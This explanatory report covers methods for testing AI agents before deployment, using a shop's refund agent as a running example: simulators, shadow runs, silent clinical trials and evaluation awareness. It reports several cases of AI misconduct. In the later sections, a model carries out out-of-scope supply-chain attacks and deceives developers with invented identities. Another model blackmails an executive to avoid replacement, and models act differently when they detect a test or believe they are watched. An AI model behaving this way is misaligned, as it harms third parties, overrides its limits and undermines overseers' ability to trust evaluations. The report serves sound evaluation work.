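Programmers can write substitute tools by hand, but *Gecko* (2026), which presents a tool simulator, notes that such tools are precise only for the uses their programmers had in mind and are hard to extend. ToolEmu (2023) instead uses a language model to simulate the tools. When the agent sends a tool call, the model writes a reply that the real tool might have given. An operator can therefore test how an agent uses a bank transfer tool without any banking software.

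*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that ToolEmu's test cases are harmless requests with something important deliberately left out, and that its emulator can set up situations in which a careless assumption does damage. For example, if a member of staff asked the shop's agent to refund "Ms Lee's order", the emulator could return two customers with that name.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the safest agent tested in ToolEmu failed 23.9% of the time, and that human judges accepted 68.8% of the detected failures as real-world risks. If that share applied equally to every agent, the safest one's rate of realistic failures would be about 16%. These figures don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the emulator made failure more likely. The judges also assessed failures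 that ToolEmu had already detected, so their assessments don't show how many it missed.

More recent work compares a model's invented results with those of real software. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested seven models on 400 tool calls. They gave each model the state of the system before the call (*s*), the call itself (*a*) and the tool's program code (*c*). The model then had to predict the tool's reply (*ô*) and a list of changes to the state (*Δ̂*):

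(*ô*, *Δ̂*) = *f*(*s*, *a*, *c*), and *ŝ*′ = Apply(*s*, *Δ̂*).

The second equation applies the predicted changes to the old state. A prediction counted as correct only if the resulting state *ŝ*′ exactly matched the state the real code produced. When a call changed nothing, all seven models were right at least 97% of the time. Their accuracy dropped sharply when a call did change the state, as the results for DeepSeek-V3.2 show.

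| Changes made by the call | Reply exactly right | State exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 100% |
| 1–2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3–6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7–12 | 26% | 4% |

An $80 refund might change the order's status, the amount refunded on the order, the payment ledger and the customer's weekly total. For actions that required three to six changes, DeepSeek usually wrote the correct reply but almost never updated the state correctly. The agent could therefore read that the refund had gone through when the simulated ledger had no entry for it. A later check of the weekly cap would use the wrong total, and the error would not be visible in the transcript.

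The scoring was strict, since one wrong value made the whole state count as wrong. The models may not have had enough information to predict some values, such as clock readings. They also ran with extended reasoning turned off. However, every prediction started from a correct state, whereas in a long simulated run each mistake would carry over to the next step. Liu and colleagues trained a small model specifically for this task, and it predicted states better than any of the seven general models.

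An operator can avoid much of the problem by keeping the simulated state in ordinary software. *MCP-Persona* (2026) simulates personal and workplace applications with code based on their observed behaviour. It compared its versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with the real ones on 50 recorded interactions, half of which had ended in failure, with both versions starting from the same data. Simulated tools based only on documentation returned generic error messages instead of the server's specific codes and formats. Those based on observed behaviour scored roughly three times as high on two measures of text similarity. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested retried more often after vague refusals, so a simulator with vague errors could lead the shop to expect retries that its real software would not cause.

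### Simulated customers

Developers usually have a language model play the customer as well. Two groups of researchers have checked this practice by having people play the customer instead. Both used τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent must follow written policies while changing orders or flight bookings in a database.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people for 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in as many as 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models playing customers made the agent look better than people did. They were wordier, more polite and more forthcoming with information. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one illustration, a real customer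 asks for help with a return "under Sarah", and the agent has to work out which Sarah. The simulated customer removes that task by opening with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make the simulator behave more like a person by giving it a prompt based on their findings. In a small trial on 50 tasks, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation produced success rates below the human figure. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions, so a lower success rate does not by itself mean that a simulation is more realistic.

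Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated customers led to both underestimates and overestimates of an agent's success with people. The same agent's success rate on retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. They then picked 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of success in simulation, and had people play the customer. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed 60% of the time in simulation. Because of how the tasks were chosen, the simulated average was 50%. The average with US participants was 45.2%, so the overall estimate was off by only about five points, even though the estimates for some levels were off by 20 or 30.

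Some of the error on the hardest tasks is a statistical effect, since the result for a task that failed in all five runs can only improve. That does not explain the drop at the 60% level, though three tasks are too few to say much about any one level. A shop might still use simulated customers to estimate its agent's overall performance, but it would have less reason to rely on them when deciding which kinds of complaint the agent can handle alone.

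The size of the error also varied between groups. The average gap between simulated and actual success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The shop could launch an agent that serves some customers noticeably worse than others without seeing this in its tests.

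Success here meant leaving the database in exactly the right state. Zhou and colleagues found that people playing the customers often disagreed with this automatic score. They judged 70.6% of the failed interactions successful, and a third of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. But a customer may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids, so the database state is still the better test of whether the agent followed the shop's rules.

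Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The shop could ask staff to play customers in 50 cases and check whether the agent does as well as it did in simulation. This test would still leave out the messages real customers write when they want their money back, which only a run on live inputs can supply.

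### Two drives on Mars

An engineering model calculates how a physical machine would respond to the commands that operators intend to send. In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used one to check a route that an AI had planned for the Mars rover Perseverance.

For 28 years, human planners had drawn rover routes as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how the team gave this job to Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Claude analysed orbital photographs and slope data, identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Before sending the drive commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables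 to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the engineers divided that part of the route more finely. Anthropic has an interest in calling the changes minor, but its example is useful because the engineers who made the correction had better information about the terrain. A digital twin can calculate how the rover will handle a patch of ground only if its description of that ground is right.

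The arrangement resembles the one proposed for office agents. Claude proposed a route, engineers and a simulator checked it, and the commands were sent in a separate step. The rover also had some autonomy, since its navigation system steers around obstacles between waypoints.

Mars missions suit this way of working for several reasons. A signal takes about 20 minutes to arrive, so engineers cannot correct the rover as it drives. They have to write a complete plan in advance anyway, so simulating it takes away little flexibility. They also know the machine well and, according to Anthropic, run this simulation every day. Finally, a mistake can end the mission, and a few hours of checking is a very small delay by comparison. In 2009, an earlier rover called Spirit drove into a sand trap and never moved again.

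Office software lacks most of these advantages. The shop's staff can watch a refund and step in within seconds, and each hour of checking makes the customer wait an hour longer. The payment software may be as predictable as a rover, but the customers are not. Orders can change between the simulation and the refund, while boulders on Mars stay put between the simulation and the drive. Someone may also write messages to mislead the shop's planner, which does not happen on Mars.

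Mistakes at the shop vary more in severity. The shop can absorb a wrong $80 refund, but it can't recall a customer's file after emailing it to a stranger, so simulation is most worth the delay for actions that can't be undone, like that email. Even on Mars, two successful drives are too few to estimate how often an AI-planned route would fail.

### Putting a forbidden action within reach

A simulation can also test whether an agent respects a limit when breaking it would help. The tester puts a forbidden option within the agent's reach, makes the task hard to finish without it, and counts how often the agent takes it. At the shop, the tester could leave a working key to the copied payment system in a file the agent can read, then make the refund tool return an error. The agent might report the error to staff, or it might use the key to pay the refund directly. In live use, this situation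 might not arise for months, and the first occurrence might cost real money.

On 28 September 2026, AISI published the results of a test of this kind, which it had run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release and on two older OpenAI models. Astra worked on a security assessment with defined targets, in a simulation with no internet connection. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra also received a summary of earlier failed attempts, which gave it a reason to look elsewhere. The simulation included third-party software outside the scope of the assessment, and AISI counted how often a model completed an attack on that software.

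Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra's methods included inventing identities to deceive the software's developers. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such activity. That was reasonable for a test of what the model would attempt, but the result does not show how the product behaves with its safeguards on.

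Unclear instructions might explain some of the attacks. AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, and Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It also often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A plain refusal might have led to fewer completed attacks. This gives the shop a reason to ensure that a reply in a conversation can never serve as an approval.

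### From a test rate to a live rate

The 29.2% describes what Astra did when the opportunity was present, the task was difficult and the classifiers were off. Ignoring other differences, the rate in live use would be

live rate = *q* × *r* × (1 − *b*),

where *q* is the share of real tasks that offer a similar opportunity, *r* is how often the agent takes it, and *b* is the share of attempts that safeguards stop. AISI's test estimates only *r*. Suppose that one task in 10,000 offered such an opportunity and no safeguard worked. A million tasks would then lead to about 29 attacks by Astra and six by Sol. If safeguards stopped 95% of attempts, Astra would complete one or two. These values of *q* and *b* are invented, and an operator would have to measure its own. The value of *r* may also be different outside the test, since AISI's main reservation is that the models may have noticed signs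 of a simulation.

A comparison between models is easier to defend than either model's rate alone, because the models faced the same conditions. But a different test can reverse their ranking. OpenAI states that, in its own alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, cites a simulation in which Astra received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's rate in that simulation was about 0.06%, less than a four-hundredth of its rate in AISI's test.

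The two tests counted different things, so both results could be right. Astra may behave better than Sol on ordinary work but worse when an attack is one of the few ways to complete a hard task. Published safety tests also disagree more generally. Li, Fung and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked them alike. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The benchmarks covered three kinds of risk, so there was no particular reason to expect agreement, but a shop that chose its model by one published score could easily have chosen a different model using another. It would learn more from a test built around its own refund tool and the situations that could lead its agent to misuse it.

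If an agent never takes the forbidden option in *n* independent runs, its true rate *p* could still be as high as the value that satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 at the usual 95% confidence level, or roughly 3/*n* for large *n*. Suppose AISI ran each model 48 times, which fits both of its percentages, and saw 14 attacks by Astra, three by Sol and none by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's true rate could then be as high as 6%, almost the same as the rate observed for Sol.

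If the shop's agent ignored the planted key in 300 runs, its true rate of using the key could still be up to 1%. If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day and one in a hundred presents a similar temptation, an agent with a 1% rate would misuse a key about once every ten days. The calculation also covers only the situation the tester built. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

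A failure in the simulation is often more useful than a clean result, because the shop can act on it without knowing the exact failure rate. If the agent uses the planted key even once, the shop can check whether its live system leaves any keys where the agent could read them. After that, repeating the test is less informative, and the tester needs a new temptation. AISI found past incidents a valuable source of these. But AISI also says that a full assessment would have to find failures no earlier model has shown, and that how to do this is an open technical question.

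## Running on live inputs with every action withheld

A shadow run takes its cases from real work, which staff continue to handle themselves, so it can include complaints that nobody thought to invent for a simulation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on training software controllers, puts the shadow run after simulation and before any limited launch.

### One complaint, handled twice

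A customer tells the shop that a kettle arrived broken. The software sends one copy of the message to a member of staff and another to the agent. The agent looks up the order with a read-only credential for the order database, then proposes an $80 refund and a reply. The gate checks the proposal against the rules and the current payment ledger. The software stores the proposal, the gate's verdict and the facts the gate used, but does not issue the refund or send the reply. The member of staff, who has not seen the proposal, handles the complaint as usual. The software later matches the staff member's record to the agent's by ticket number.

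| Staff paid | Agent proposed | Gate's verdict | What the shop should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $80 | Approve | Nothing, unless both were wrong |
| $40 | $80 | Approve | Who judged the damage correctly? |
| $80 | $80 | Block | Is the rule too strict, or did staff break it? |
| Nothing | $900 | Escalate | What led the agent to propose $900? |

Differences between staff practice and the rules are hard to find without shadow mode, because they often come from unwritten habits. For example, staff might always refund the delivery charge on broken goods, although no rule mentions it. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to introducing agents in small and medium-sized companies, calls shadow mode the most important discipline in its 90-day plan. According to the guide, shadow mode should expose missing data, fragile integrations, needless escalations and corrections that employees make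 unnoticed.

Staff decisions are an imperfect standard, though. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, had research staff read clinical notes and grade the side effects of cancer treatment. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among staff working alone was 0.22 on one set of notes and 0.51 on the other. When they could see an AI agent's answers, agreement rose to between 0.82 and 0.85. The odds of a completely correct answer also rose, but accuracy on the severity grades alone showed no clear change. One explanation is that people tend to accept a proposal they are shown, whether or not it is right. The shop should therefore hide the agent's proposals from the staff who handle the cases. When the staff and the agent disagree, a second reviewer could choose between their answers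 without knowing which is the agent's.

### When only the rule is on trial

Log-only enforcement produces similar records, but the agent is live, so its refunds go through, and the operator is testing only a new rule. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes this for AgentCore, an Amazon service for running agents that uses Cedar rules. Each rule is set to ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY. The service evaluates both kinds on every request, but only the active rules affect the decision. If the shop added its $300 weekly cap as a log-only rule, a customer's fourth $80 refund would still be paid, and the log would record that the cap would have stopped it.

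The service counts how often a trial rule matches a request and how often it would have changed the decision. AWS treats a sustained zero in the second count as a sign that activating the rule will not block current traffic. But a rule that never matches anything because of a mistyped condition would also score zero, so the shop needs to see the rule match at least one refund that should be stopped.

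The count of changed decisions can also be misleading when trial rules interact, because the service evaluates each one alongside the active rules but separately from other trial rules. Suppose the shop's only active rule permits refunds up to $100, and the shop is testing a higher limit of $150 and the weekly cap. A customer who has already received $250 that week asks for $120. The log counts this as a refund that the higher limit would newly allow, although the cap would block it if both trial rules were active.

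Live payments also affect the count. If a $300 weekly cap is log-only and a customer receives four $90 refunds, the total reaches $360, so the log flags the fourth refund and also a later one of $30. An active cap would have blocked the fourth $90 refund and allowed the $30 one, which would have brought the total to exactly $300.

AgentCore has a second setting, also called LOG_ONLY, that applies to the whole policy engine and can lead to a more dangerous mistake. With that setting, no rule can deny anything, even if the rule itself is active. An example in AWS's documentation allows an agent to process refunds only below $500. With the engine in log-only mode, a $900 refund would go through and the log would record a denial. A shop that chose this setting thinking it was starting a shadow run would be letting its agent issue real refunds with no policy enforced.

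Log-only enforcement is useful for tightening the rules on an agent that the shop already trusts with money, and for tuning checks that return a score, such as a filter for abusive messages. AWS recommends collecting scores from days or weeks of real traffic, labelling a sample by hand, and then choosing the threshold. The shop could do the same in a shadow run before the agent pays anyone.

### With no way to act

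A shadow run usually relies on a switch that turns execution off. In the strictest version, nobody has built the execution layer, so there is nothing to switch off. The shop has a planning layer and a gate, but no refund code or payment key.

Mistakes do little harm when every action is withheld. A wrong proposal to refund $900 only adds a log entry that someone has to read. The people who write the rules also see real complaints while changes are still easy to make. They might discover that many customers pay partly by gift card, so a refund proposal needs two amounts. If they learn this before anyone writes the payment software, no one has to rewrite it. The system also has no payment key, so the model cannot misuse one, either on its own initiative or because of text planted in its input.

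The agent still needs credentials to read orders, however, and it could leak what it reads through a web request unless the shop also blocks outside requests.

The main practical objection to withholding actions is that faults in the step that carries them out stay hidden. A shadow run can still reveal problems in the incoming data, as it did for CHARTwatch, a hospital system that predicts which patients are about to deteriorate. *From compute to care* reports that the team began running it silently in November 2019 and planned to launch four months later. They found faulty database connections for medication records and nurses' notes, and removed both sources without any loss of performance. The hospital was also switching to a more sensitive version of a blood test, so the team rescaled the results. The COVID-19 pandemic then extended the silent period by six months.

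At the shop, comparable faults in carrying out actions would include a payment sent twice after a lost connection. None of these can appear while there is no payment software. The shop could test that software separately in a simulator, but the agent and the software might each pass their own tests and still not work together. If the agent writes 80 to mean dollars and the payment software reads the number as cents, the customer receives 80 cents.

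Reviewers may also behave differently when proposals have no consequences. Approving a bad refund in a shadow run loses the shop no money, so they may read less carefully. They may instead be too strict, because refusing a good refund does not upset a customer. The approval rate in the shadow run may therefore not match the rate after launch. The shop can at least measure attention by mixing in proposals it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch.

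### After the first mistake

The hardest objection to answer is that the agent never sees the results of its own actions. Suppose the agent proposes asking a customer for a photograph of a broken kettle, but a member of staff pays the refund at once. The customer then writes to thank the shop, and the agent's next proposal responds to that message. The shop never learns what the customer would have written if asked for a photograph, or how the agent would have handled the reply.

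The same thing happens in driving. Tesla has used the term "shadow mode" since 2016 for driving software that runs in the background while a person steers. If the software would have drifted towards the kerb, the person keeps the car in its lane, so the next camera image shows a well-placed car. The record shows a small steering error but not whether the software could have recovered from it.

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying a demonstrator, have worked out how much this can matter. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates a result by Ross and Bagnell from 2010. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation. In the situations the demonstrator reaches, the program chooses a different action with probability *e* at each step. If a wrong step costs at most 1, the program's extra cost over *T* steps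 is at most of the order of

min(*T*, *eT*²).

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) explains the square. One mistake can take the program into a situation that the demonstrator never encountered, where it is more likely to make another mistake and end up somewhere even less familiar. The simplest derivation assumes the worst, which is that every step after the first mistake is also wrong. The first mistake comes at step *t* with probability *e*(1 − *e*)ᵗ⁻¹ and spoils the remaining *T* − *t* + 1 steps, so the expected cost is

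Σ *e*(1 − *e*)ᵗ⁻¹(*T* − *t* + 1), summed from *t* = 1 to *T*.

An agent that differs from staff on 1% of steps (*e* = 0.01) would average 0.2 wrong steps in a 20-step case (*T* = 20) if each mistake affected only its own step. The sum gives about 1.97, nearly ten times as many, and the simpler expression *eT*² gives a looser upper limit of 4. The number of wrong steps can never exceed *T*, a cap that *eT*² reaches at this error rate when a case lasts 100 steps. A shadow run would record 99% agreement whether the agent was going to average 0.2 or 1.97 wrong steps per case when live.

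The argument depends only on the program's error rate, so it also applies to a language model that never trained on the shop's records. But staff sometimes handle the same situation differently, and some of the program's differences from their choices are harmless or even improvements, so the shop would need to count only those that a reviewer judged to be mistakes.

The bound also describes a worst case. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that Ross and Bagnell proved the *T*² relation cannot be improved for simple copying, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) adds that a problem with only three possible situations can reach this limit. Mistakes are easier to correct in many customer conversations. If the agent looks up the wrong order, the customer will probably point this out, and a capable agent can start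 again. The *T*² relation also depends on harm building up at every step. If the shop cares only whether a case contained a mistake, a bad case counts as 1 however long it lasts, and the bound becomes *eT*, or 20%. The exact chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

The problem does not arise in single-step tasks. When *T* = 1, the bound is *e*, so the error rate in the shadow run carries over to live use, provided the cases are similar. Tasks that involve several lookups can still count as single-step, because the agent can look things up during a shadow run and see the true results. Only withheld actions prevent it from seeing what would have happened next. An agent that reads a complaint, checks the order, proposes one refund and closes the case therefore has *T* = 1, even if it made several tool calls. For longer conversations, such as a ten-message exchange with the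 customer, *T* is greater than 1. The shop could score these cases only up to the point where the agent and the staff first do something different, and treat the rest as untested.

The gate has a similar problem, even with single-step cases. As in a dry run, its ledger omits refunds the agent has already proposed, so the gate could approve a fourth $80 refund that it would stop in live use. The shop can fix the arithmetic by keeping a separate total of approved proposals, but it still cannot know whether a customer who had received the first refund would have written again.

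### How many clean proposals are enough

Suppose reviewers check 3,000 refund proposals that the gate approved and find no violations of the shop's policy. As with clean simulated runs, the 95% upper bound on the true violation rate is about 3/*n* for *n* independent cases (3 is approximately −ln 0.05), or 0.1% here. If the shop grew to 2,000 refunds a day, a rate at that bound would still mean two violations a day on average.

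If a shadow run covers every refund for *d* days without a violation, the upper bound is 3/*d* violations a day. The bound doesn't depend on how many refunds the shop handles, because a busier shop gathers evidence faster but would also make mistakes faster once live. The 3,000 proposals are a day and a half of work. A clean 30-day run lowers the bound to one violation every ten days, and a clean 90-day run lowers it to one a month. If the run has one violation, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

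The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every violation. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and 3,000 apparently clean proposals are consistent with up to four violations a day. The shop can use the proposals with planted mistakes to estimate how many violations its reviewers miss.

Published experiments often have far fewer trials. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, studied what happens when an agent's software shortens a long history and drops a rule the agent is supposed to follow. In one test with five models, none of the 90 runs produced an unsafe proposal, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.3%. If the runs were split equally among the models, the bound for each model would be about 15%. Santos-Grueiro rightly concludes only that a missing rule was not enough by itself to establish unsafe behaviour.

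Pooling five models also makes the assumption of independence less plausible, and the shop's own data would have the same problem. Suppose a faulty shipment leads to groups of ten nearly identical complaints, and the agent treats every complaint in a group the same way. The 3,000 proposals then amount to only 300 independent trials, which raises the bound to 1%, or 20 violations a day. Cases can also be related in less obvious ways. A shadow run in February contains no Christmas returns, so adding more February cases does little to show how the agent would handle Christmas returns.

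Shadow runs are a particularly weak test for fraud. Nobody can profit from tricking an agent that does not pay, so the people most likely to try may not appear until after launch. A clean shadow run therefore gives a bound only for customers like those who wrote in during the run. Simulated runs with planted temptations and attacks have to cover the others.

The count also applies only to the version of the agent that produced it. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering a new validation after any change to the model, prompts, task instructions, knowledge sources or permissions. If the shop rewrites the prompt on day 20 of a 30-day run, only the last ten days provide evidence about the current agent. The shop can rerun the earlier messages through the new version, but if it wrote the new prompt to fix mistakes on those messages, good results on them are weaker evidence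 than good results on new ones.

### Silent trials in hospitals

Medical researchers have for years used shadow runs, which they usually call silent trials, to test software that makes predictions about patients. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) list several other names for these trials in *Artificial intelligence in context* and argue that hospitals lack evidence of how the software performs at their own sites.

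A trial in Toronto shows why local evidence is useful. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe training a model to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On images held back from the original data, its AUROC was 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of scoring a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. The team then ran the model on new patients for about five months while the doctors, who could not see its predictions, treated them as usual. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and the model classified every kidney as obstructed.

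The model did worse on the new patients mainly because their images were PNG files, while the original images were JPEGs. When Kwong and colleagues saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUROC rose to 0.85. The new patients were also younger, and their obstructed kidneys were more often on the right side, but adjusting for age and side made almost no difference. Because the team had found the format fix using these same patients, they retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on different patients, where its AUROC was 0.91. No doctor had acted on the faulty predictions.

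Language model agents can also do worse on incoming work than in earlier tests. Before bringing in the research staff, Gallifant and colleagues ran their agent silently for three months on 884 new clinical notes. They measured F₁, a score out of 1 that falls when a system misses real cases or reports false ones. The agent had scored 0.92 at detecting current side effects in older notes, but in the silent run it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The later scores combine several kinds of label, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in how doctors wrote their notes and in the mix of patients.

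These studies compare results on old data with results from a silent run, so they show what a silent run adds to earlier tests. There is much less evidence on whether silent results predict live ones. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 studies of clinical AI after development that met its criteria, and few of those monitored systems in live use.

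Live results can also be harder to interpret. El Arab and colleagues describe research in which a successful model appeared to get worse after launch. If a model correctly warns that a patient will deteriorate and doctors prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the data. A silent prediction avoids this problem because it cannot change the outcome. But because nobody acts on the prediction, a silent trial cannot show whether doing so would have helped. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as a way to study how a model behaves under real conditions, and randomized trials as the stronger test of whether patients benefit.

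One hospital study compared ten months of running a warning system silently with ten months of running it live. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* reports that deaths among patients the system identified as at risk fell significantly in the live period. But deaths also fell among patients who triggered no alerts, so staff training, new routines or extra attention to deteriorating patients may have caused some or all of the improvement. The shop would have the same difficulty explaining a fall in refund errors after its agent went live.

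Running the silent and live versions at the same time avoids much of this confusion. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, did this with AI Consult, a tool that reviews a clinician's notes during a visit and returns a green, yellow or red alert. One group of clinicians saw the alerts, while for the other group the tool recorded them without showing them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that in the first month, visits ended with an unresolved red alert only slightly less often when clinicians could see the alerts. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found most were good, so the clinicians were often ignoring sound advice.

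A silent trial alone would have shown that the alerts were good, but not that people would ignore them. The shop's agent would pay small refunds on its own but has to pass larger ones to staff. A shadow run can show whether it escalates the right cases, but not whether staff with a queue of waiting customers will read the evidence before they click "approve".

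## Whether agents behave the same when their actions are real

A shadow run assumes that the agent would propose the same refunds if the shop were going to pay them. But a model can sometimes infer from its surroundings that it is in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and it may then act differently. If the shop's agent followed the refund rules only when it took the customer to be fictional, a month of staging without violations would reveal little about how it would behave after launch.

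### How well models recognise a test

Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers scored 0.996. All nine models tended to overestimate how often they were in a test.

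Those models are now old. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI has found that each new generation of its models is better at detecting tests. The strongest ones more easily notice inconsistent tool replies, synthetic data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. The payment key that a tester leaves for the shop's agent to find is one such obstacle.

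Developers mostly measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks that the task looks like a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* puts the rate in behavioural audits at 10% to 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Neo Research reported rates of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro in scenarios that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. The rates depend heavily on the scenario, so they don't show which model is most aware in general.

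A model may recognise a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models with a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The probe separated test prompts from real conversations in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

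*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes respond overwhelmingly to the structured formats typical of benchmarks and fail on free-form prompts. Heidari and colleagues compared real chats with benchmark questions, so their probe may partly be detecting format. Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning text better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

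### Blackmail in scenarios called real

An agent's ability to recognise a test matters here only if it changes what the agent does. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 managed email for a fictional company. It read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that day. Anthropic had written the scenario to suggest that blackmail was the model's only way to avoid replacement. In one version, Anthropic included a notice with instructions to consider first whether the situation was an evaluation or a real deployment.

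In 500 runs, Opus 4 stated that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and in a real deployment 21.4% of the time, and gave no answer in the rest. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it called real (59 of 107) and 6.5% of those it called an evaluation (21 of 324). Pooling the two groups gives a blackmail rate of 18.6%, about a third of the rate in the runs it called real.

The gap is a correlation, because the model itself decided in each run whether to call the scenario real. It might have been more likely to do so when it was already reasoning towards blackmail. Anthropic warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its output, so nobody can be sure what the model believed.

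The notice may also have created some of the suspicion it was meant to measure. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied several open models in scenarios of this type and found almost no stated awareness in most of them. Removing instructions that asked a model to reflect on its thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. Opus 4 had often blackmailed without the notice. Anthropic takes this as a hint that models may assume a situation is real unless someone questions it.

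### Changing what the model believes

To test whether belief causes the difference, an experimenter has to change the belief and keep the task the same, most easily by adding a statement to the prompt. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how much models' own values biased their answers in a task involving a bet and a donation. Adding a sentence that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias and made almost all the models mention the evaluation more often. But the sentence also stated that the prompt was designed to test the model's behaviour, which a model might treat as an instruction to be careful.

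Ray, Srivastava and colleagues varied oversight instead. They gave ten models everyday dilemmas, a rule to follow, and a cue that their answers either might or would not be monitored. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the average gap in compliance between the two conditions ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. The shop could apply this result by telling the agent, in both staging and live use, that someone may review its actions. This would be true, because the shop's gate records every proposal in both settings, and it would remove one difference between them.

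A second method is to edit the model's written reasoning. In a study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, added or removed passages in which a model considered that it might be in an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that these edits changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites later work by Knecht and colleagues, in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open models. Stated awareness can therefore affect behaviour, but the size of the effect in one model does not reliably predict its size in another.

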